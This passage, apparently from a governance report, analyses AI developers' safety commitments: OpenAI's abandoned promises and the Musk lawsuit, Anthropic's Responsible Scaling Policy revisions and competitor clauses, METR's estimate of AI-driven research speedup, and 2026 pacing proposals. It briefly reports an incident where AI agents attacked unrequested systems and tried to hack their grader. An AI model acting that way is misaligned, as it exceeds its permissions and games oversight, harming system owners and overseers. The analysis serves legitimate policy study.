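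Another objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could go to people in other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the proposal as a middle ground between taxation and voluntary giving. No frontier developer is known to have adopted the proposal.

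### Who could hold OpenAI to its word

Vague wording explains only part of what happened to OpenAI's promises. Who could enforce or change each promise mattered at least as much. The profit cap had a clear trigger, a sum of money that accountants could check, and OpenAI still abolished it.

| Promise | Who judged the trigger | Who could enforce it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause | OpenAI's board, later with an expert panel | OpenAI and Microsoft, as parties to the contract | The two companies together |
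| Stop-and-assist pledge | OpenAI | Nobody had a clear right to | OpenAI |
| Profit cap | OpenAI, from its accounts | The nonprofit, and state attorneys general who oversee charities | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general did not object |

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $40 million, tried to enforce its nonprofit mission in court. He accused the company of breaching a charitable trust and Microsoft of helping it do so. At the trial in spring 2026, he conceded that no contract had set terms for his donations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), and said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter. OpenAI's lawyer argued that the money came without conditions and that Musk therefore had no trust to enforce. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to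 $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The law allowed three years to sue. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when in his view Microsoft's investment removed the profit caps, while OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019, the Daily Journal reported. The dispute shows why it is hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons in stages. Someone who sues at the first sign of change may not be able to show a breach yet, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the breach is obvious.

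The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power because they could have challenged the restructuring before it happened, and they used that power to bargain. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office, announced concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and give priority to safety. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, but the restructuring removed the profit caps.

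The Foundation also had to appoint a director who did not sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, two of the Foundation's eleven directors were then not on the company's board. The other nine would have to enforce the Foundation's mission against a company they also direct.

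## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's competitor clause

Anthropic tied its safety promises to narrower triggers than the arrival of AGI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed dangerous capabilities that future models might have. Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards if models developed those capabilities, and to pause until the safeguards were ready. It has revised the policy eight times. The largest revision, in February 2026, made its promises to delay depend on how close and how careful its rivals are. OpenAI had already allowed itself, in April 2025, to relax its safeguards if a rival behaved carelessly.

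### The 2023 design

When Anthropic wrote the policy, its models could do little more than chat. Anthropic (2026) says it aimed to prepare for risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the standard for the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as more capable models came closer.

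Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models at least every three months, and whenever their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests had to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model should not have been able to go from safe to dangerous between two tests. If a test flagged a model, Anthropic could not deploy it, or in some cases train it further, until the required safeguards were in place.

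Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave this design its common name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The design appealed because people who disagreed about whether dangerous models would ever exist could still agree on what to do if they did. A developer that expected no danger gave up nothing by signing, and one that expected danger had a reason to build the safeguards early, since late safeguards would delay its work. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

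OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's announcement.

### What happened to the triggers before 2026

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic began changing the triggers long before it dropped the general promise to pause.

| Trigger or rule in the early policy | What Anthropic did with it |
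|---|---|
| A model can copy itself and keep running without human help | Stopped treating it as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 in October 2024; it now led only to more tests and faster preparation |
| A model can greatly speed up AI research | Added as a trigger in October 2024, then split into two levels in March 2025 |
| A model can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Added a higher threshold, for help to state weapons programmes, in March 2025; activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution |
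| Tests must leave a sixfold margin | Dropped as a fixed requirement in October 2024, because the science could not support so precise a number |
| Anthropic defines the tests for the next level before it reaches the current one | Dropped in March 2025 |

Some of these changes followed lapses. In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and the three-day delay did no harm. But a company that misses its own deadline can usually find a good reason to extend it, and no lender or treaty partner had to agree to the longer interval.

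Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 is the best evidence in the policy's favour. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could meaningfully help someone build a weapon, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. They included classifiers (separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous content). Anthropic therefore applied the trigger more strictly than its wording required. It also reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the episode is little evidence of what it would do if compliance were expensive.

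Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had made the security half of the ASL-3 standard easier to meet by narrowing it. The standard had already exempted Anthropic from protecting its model weights against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, that these people were more likely to get it by tricking the safeguards than by stealing the weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. Critics could reply that a single theft is enough to give any number of people an unguarded copy.

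By contrast, Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6, thereby doing much of what the threshold would have required.

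### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, a complete rewrite of the policy took effect. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

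Anthropic's main argument is about collective action, since the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

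Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence this weak could not persuade other companies or governments to act, and the US federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels. The research institute RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights, which would stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

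Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It preferred to change its commitment openly before having to meet it.

The two lists differ most clearly on models that can automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of projects: ambitious security research, records of all its critical development work that AI systems would search for threats, and regular checks on how its models behave. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. A company could complete all of Anthropic's projects and still be unable to make that argument.

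In exchange for the weaker promise, Anthropic accepted more disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and grade its own progress on them. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies would impose the risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with those companies. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that can appoint directors, must approve the report. These requirements act somewhat like the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner thought an escape clause needed, but the penalty is light because the board and the trust are part of Anthropic's own governance and the revenue from a frontier model is very large.

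### When Appendix A requires a delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios. Anthropic calls these promises competitor-contingent commitments, meaning they apply only if rivals are behind or have taken comparable precautions.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Response | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
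| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, as far as Anthropic can judge it | Yes, until it has caught up |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

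A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research. The two scenarios that require a delay therefore cannot apply until Anthropic reaches that conclusion. General upleveling has no such condition and applies now, but it never requires the company to wait.

When Anthropic is in the lead, the scenario asks it to delay only until it completes its safety argument or a competitor catches up. Suppose that Anthropic is five months ahead and needs eight months to make the argument. If a competitor catches up after five months, Anthropic may proceed with the argument unfinished. If it needed only three months, it would resume with a two-month lead.

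What happens in the other cases depends on how close the rivals are and how they behave.

| | Every close rival is careful | At least one close rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close | Delay until Anthropic matches them | No delay required |
| Rivals are clearly behind | Delay while the lead lasts | Delay while the lead lasts |

In the bottom row no rival is close, so the rivals' behaviour makes no difference. The top right-hand cell is the dangerous one, because several companies have models that can automate AI research and at least one of them lacks adequate safeguards. This is the sort of race OpenAI's Charter was meant to prevent, but Appendix A does not require Anthropic to do anything extra there. The company has reserved the right to act, and since April the appendix has included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the scenarios do not cover,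 which does not commit it to pausing. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company did announce such a delay on 30 November.

Uncertainty about a competitor has the same effect as knowing that it is careless. If Anthropic cannot tell how advanced a competitor's unreleased models are, it lacks clear evidence that it is in the lead, and if it cannot tell how good the competitor's safeguards are, it lacks strong evidence that the competitor is careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to decide whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The EU set a similarly demanding standard when it waited for proof of comparable effort before deepening its emissions cut, and it never adopted the deeper target.

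### Doubling the rate of progress

Two of the three scenarios depend on the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has worded three different ways within five months.

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of the AI progress of 2018–2024 into one year |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
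| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same test of replacement, or AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI help and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

The last two versions also require that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend points to still faster progress. The April text required only that this further acceleration "could" follow, while the July text requires that it "seems likely".

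Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses an example to define a doubled rate of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, models gain a factor of 9. At twice that rate, models make two years' progress in one year, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

Readers of the February version had pointed out that the trigger could also refer to a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic replied that it meant a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Part of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, which AI assistants do not speed up. If that part is half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In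 Cotra's simple model, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour available, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and raise total progress by only about a fifth, so a trigger based on productivity would have fired much sooner.

The July revision added a second condition on the rate of progress. Let R be the actual rate, C the rate that Anthropic would expect now without AI help, and H the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The revision kept the April condition, R ≥ 2C, and added R ≥ 2H, which raises the threshold whenever H is greater than C.

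| Situation | H | C | R | Met in April version? | Met in July version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas have become harder to find | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Yes (2.1 times C) | No (1.5 times H) |
| Computing power has grown unusually fast | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | No (1.75 times C) | No |
| Nothing but AI help has changed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic made the change because of the situation with harder ideas. It explained that if overall progress were steady or slowing, and AI merely stopped it from slowing further, the trend might well continue without speeding up. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. That reason is sensible, but adding a condition can only make a trigger fire later or not at all, and Anthropic added this one while its models were approaching the threshold.

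### What METR found inside Anthropic

In the Risk Report it published in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company compared its progress with what it would have achieved without AI, and had become less confident in this comparison because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

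In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its finding on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

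On the same day, METR published its own study of the speed of research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

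METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, so outsiders who see only released models may notice the acceleration late. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

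These figures compare the observed rate with an earlier observed rate (R/H in the notation above), not with the rate of progress today without AI (R/C). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, a guess that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. This allows a rough estimate of R/C. If H is 1 and R is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, of which AI would account for 0.72. Without AI the rate would be about 1.18, so R/C would be about 1.6. On this reading, Anthropic is close to the threshold on R/H and well short of it on R/C. With the same 80 per cent share, R would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be twice C. If AI accounted for all the acceleration, twice the old rate would be enough.

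The baseline is uncertain too. AI was already helping with research in 2025, so progress without it may have been slower than METR's baseline, which would make the true ratio higher. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate over at least three generations of models, which may have been faster than METR's average, and that would make the ratio lower.

Cotra concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". She summarised the threshold as a doubling of the old rate that is plausibly due to AI, and did not treat the comparison with today's rate without AI as a separate test. The wording partly supports her reading, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, and progress was still speeding up. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was in the document that American companies file before selling shares to the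 public, where the law gives them a reason not to understate risks.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and said it was protecting details that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and could publish its own overall conclusions. This still improves on self-assessment, because an independent group saw the data and publicly disagreed with the company, but METR has no power over the result. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

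Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. Anthropic is not known to have declared that any Appendix A scenario applies. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it had activated part of the policy, but which part is unclear. If Anthropic does declare the research threshold met, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. It will also have to decide whether it is in the lead and, if not, whether all its close rivals are careful. If either is true, it could have to delay.

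### OpenAI's permission to loosen

OpenAI put its competitor clause into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened and has changed the risk.
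- It must judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The requirement for rigorous confirmation is stricter than the standard the naval powers applied in 1938. But OpenAI does the confirming itself, and it also judges the effect on overall risk, which is difficult to judge one company at a time. Suppose that a careless release has raised the chance of a serious attack by 5 percentage points, and that five other developers could each loosen their safeguards, adding a further 0.3 points apiece. Each could reasonably call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would add 1.5 points. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but that minimum falls whenever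 a less careful developer releases something worse.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and its framework commits it to announcing any use. When its Astra model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September 2026, the company strengthened its safeguards and accepted a delay.

OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may loosen them if a rival is careless, while Anthropic need not delay a highly capable model unless its rivals are behind or careful. The two policies therefore have similar results when a careless rival is close behind, since OpenAI may loosen its safeguards and Anthropic need not delay. On paper, OpenAI's clause is safer when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic need not delay without clear evidence that its rivals are behind or careful.

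Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made that exception the normal rule.

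Other developers refer to their rivals less precisely. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warns that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but it sets no standard of evidence. Meta's February 2025 framework called for the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A rival can affect that trigger without any competitor clause, because Meta's model is no longer unique once another model offers the same help. xAI's August 2025 framework relied on fixed numerical limits, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for dangerous information about weapons. That limit does not change when competitors' safeguards get worse, although xAI can change it at any time.

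### A broken promise or a realistic one

Anthropic's critics see the history of the policy as a textbook case of time inconsistency. The company promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and the promise brought it trust, staff and influence over legislation. It withdrew the promise just as keeping it might have become expensive. People had wanted a binding promise because they expected competition and wanted the commitment to hold when it came. By Anthropic's own account, the situation that justified the rewrite had not yet occurred.

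Another complaint concerns how Anthropic made the change. It redefined the research threshold twice in less than five months without needing agreement from anyone outside the company, and both changes ruled out readings under which the trigger would have fired earlier. An Enel bondholder or a bank with a covenant would have had grounds to sue, but people who joined Anthropic or supported it because of the original policy had none. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, also warned in TIME magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger may grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm.

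Some critics also reject the assumption that Anthropic is merely responding to other companies' race. METR found that the company had roughly doubled its own pace. If Anthropic is among the leaders, its releases push rivals to hurry, and a pause would relieve some of that pressure. Techkoll reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself.

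The defence rests on the claim that pausing alone could raise the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 4. If Anthropic stops, its 1 point disappears, but the rival may gain its customers and researchers, and the world loses Anthropic's safety work and its voice in policy. The total was 5 points, so the pause raises the risk if the rival's contribution grows past 5 and is worthwhile if it stays below that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took the more pessimistic view of a pause, telling TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models.

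Nobody has measured how a rival's risk would change, so the argument may be right but is unproven. It is stronger for a long halt than for a delay of a few weeks, in which a leading company would lose few customers or staff. Every developer can also make the same argument. If five companies each conclude that pausing alone is futile, none will pause, even if all would prefer to pause together. Anthropic also has billions of dollars at stake in reaching one answer, which is a good reason to want someone else to check it.

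Defenders have a better case on the higher safety levels. Anthropic had never defined most of them, and a promise to meet a security standard that nobody can currently achieve would have led to either an indefinite halt or a quiet reinterpretation. Changing the policy openly, with reasons and a published changelog, at least let people see what they had lost. Under the new version, Anthropic also gave an outside group access that no earlier version had required, which allowed METR's November findings to become public. Since April, the company has let its trust demand external reviews and approve the reviewers. These gains make it easier to see whether the trigger condition has been met, but do little to ensure that a delay follows.

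Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware reported this in June and said it was "obviously not going to happen".

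## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI: waiting periods and common limits

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two steps it was taking without waiting for its rivals to slow down. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Both are forms of pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed another form of pacing, a limit on how well models may predict text until developers can monitor them better.

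### From a staff statement to company promises

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* explained that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but their signatures did not commit their companies to anything. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

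In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

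Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic bound itself only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The second step was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

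According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also advocated embedded evaluators or similar measures across the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the accord as an agreement by developers to establish standards and best practices for safety (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). By his description, the developers have promised to write standards but have not yet accepted a limit on what they may train.

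On 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits for all developers, citing the September essay. This was OpenAI's most specific answer to Amodei. The limits bind nobody until developers agree to a number. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, which outlined a federal law and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days and begins when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the wording quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

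That wording allows researchers to use the new model immediately for safety or security work, and to keep using the previous model for anything. A cheaper model that does not advance the frontier never triggers the waiting period. Some cases will be borderline because a tool that speeds up safety experiments may speed up other experiments too, and Anthropic decides what a project is aimed at.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a new model can start work on its successor the day it is finished, each generation shortens the time to the next, and a compulsory wait interrupts that process. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

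A fixed waiting period becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. If a company finishes a frontier model every 180 days, a 14-day wait takes up 8 per cent of the interval between models. If it finishes one every 45 days, the same wait takes up 31 per cent, and a 60-day wait would be longer than the interval itself.

But researchers keep working with the old model during the wait. Suppose that a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one did. Without a wait, the company does the equivalent of 60 × 1.2 = 72 days of old-model research before the next model arrives. With a 14-day wait, it does 14 days with the old model and the equivalent of 46 × 1.2 = 55.2 with the new one, for a total of 69.2, which is only about 4 per cent less.

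Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the longer wait adds only about a third of a year. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the effect is small for a more general reason, which is that researchers can still use a model only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

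### Which steps have triggers

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company said it wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. It said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees are moving to such work from teams that make models more capable. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

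Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. These steps differ in how much they leave to Anthropic's judgement.

| Step | Condition | Response | Trigger or discretion? |
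|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | No capability research with that model for 14 days | A trigger, though Anthropic judges whether it is met |
| A longer wait | None stated | None fixed | Discretion |
| Delay of pretraining to January | None | At least six weeks | Discretion |
| Extension beyond January | Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security progress | Further delay of no fixed length | Mostly discretion |
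| Pause in general releases | Misuse classifiers are not yet good enough | No general release until they improve | Mostly discretion |
| Waiting period in law | A developer finishes training a new frontier model | 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research | A trigger, if Congress enacts it |

Only the 14-day wait works like a clause in a treaty or a bond, because a specific event starts it and its length is known. The January extension has a date and a subject but no standard for deciding whether Anthropic should be satisfied. Two people could read the same security report and disagree, and the decision would rest with the one whose company was losing time.

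Amodei also did not present these steps as required by Anthropic's existing policy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company had delayed proactively. Constantin writes that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. That goes further than the company's share filing, and the difference matters because crossing the threshold could trigger Appendix A's required delays.

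With a law, the decision would no longer be Anthropic's. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, and broader measures to pace frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. States could set stricter rules in most areas. Companies that complied with the law could still be sued for harm they caused, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

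A law's main advantage is that it would make every American developer wait, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. Congress could still shorten the wait, as it softened its own budget cuts, but it would need a majority in a public vote, whereas Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait with an internal decision.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pachocki's proposal uses a trigger that developers already measure. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

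To find out how well this has worked, researchers give the model text that it has not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and researchers record the probability that it gave to "chocolate". They do the same for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

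L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, and L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss is better, and a model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, about 0.77.

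Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He argues that training mostly produces a predictor of text, or equivalently a way to compress it, and that developers' other techniques largely make use of the intelligence this creates. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of his figures. The last column below converts each loss, L, into the probability the model typically gave the correct token, e^(−L).

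| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in what they can do. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 range and admits that developers may not be testing for them.

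### A limit that binds sooner when progress speeds up

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

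The proposal sets a level of capability, and the rate of progress determines when developers reach it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show how much that date can move. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, they fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

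Suppose that developers had agreed on a limit 0.05 below the current level. At the old rate they would have reached it in

0.05 / 0.022 = 2.3 years,

and at the new rate they would reach it in

0.05 / 0.156 = 0.32 years, or about four months.

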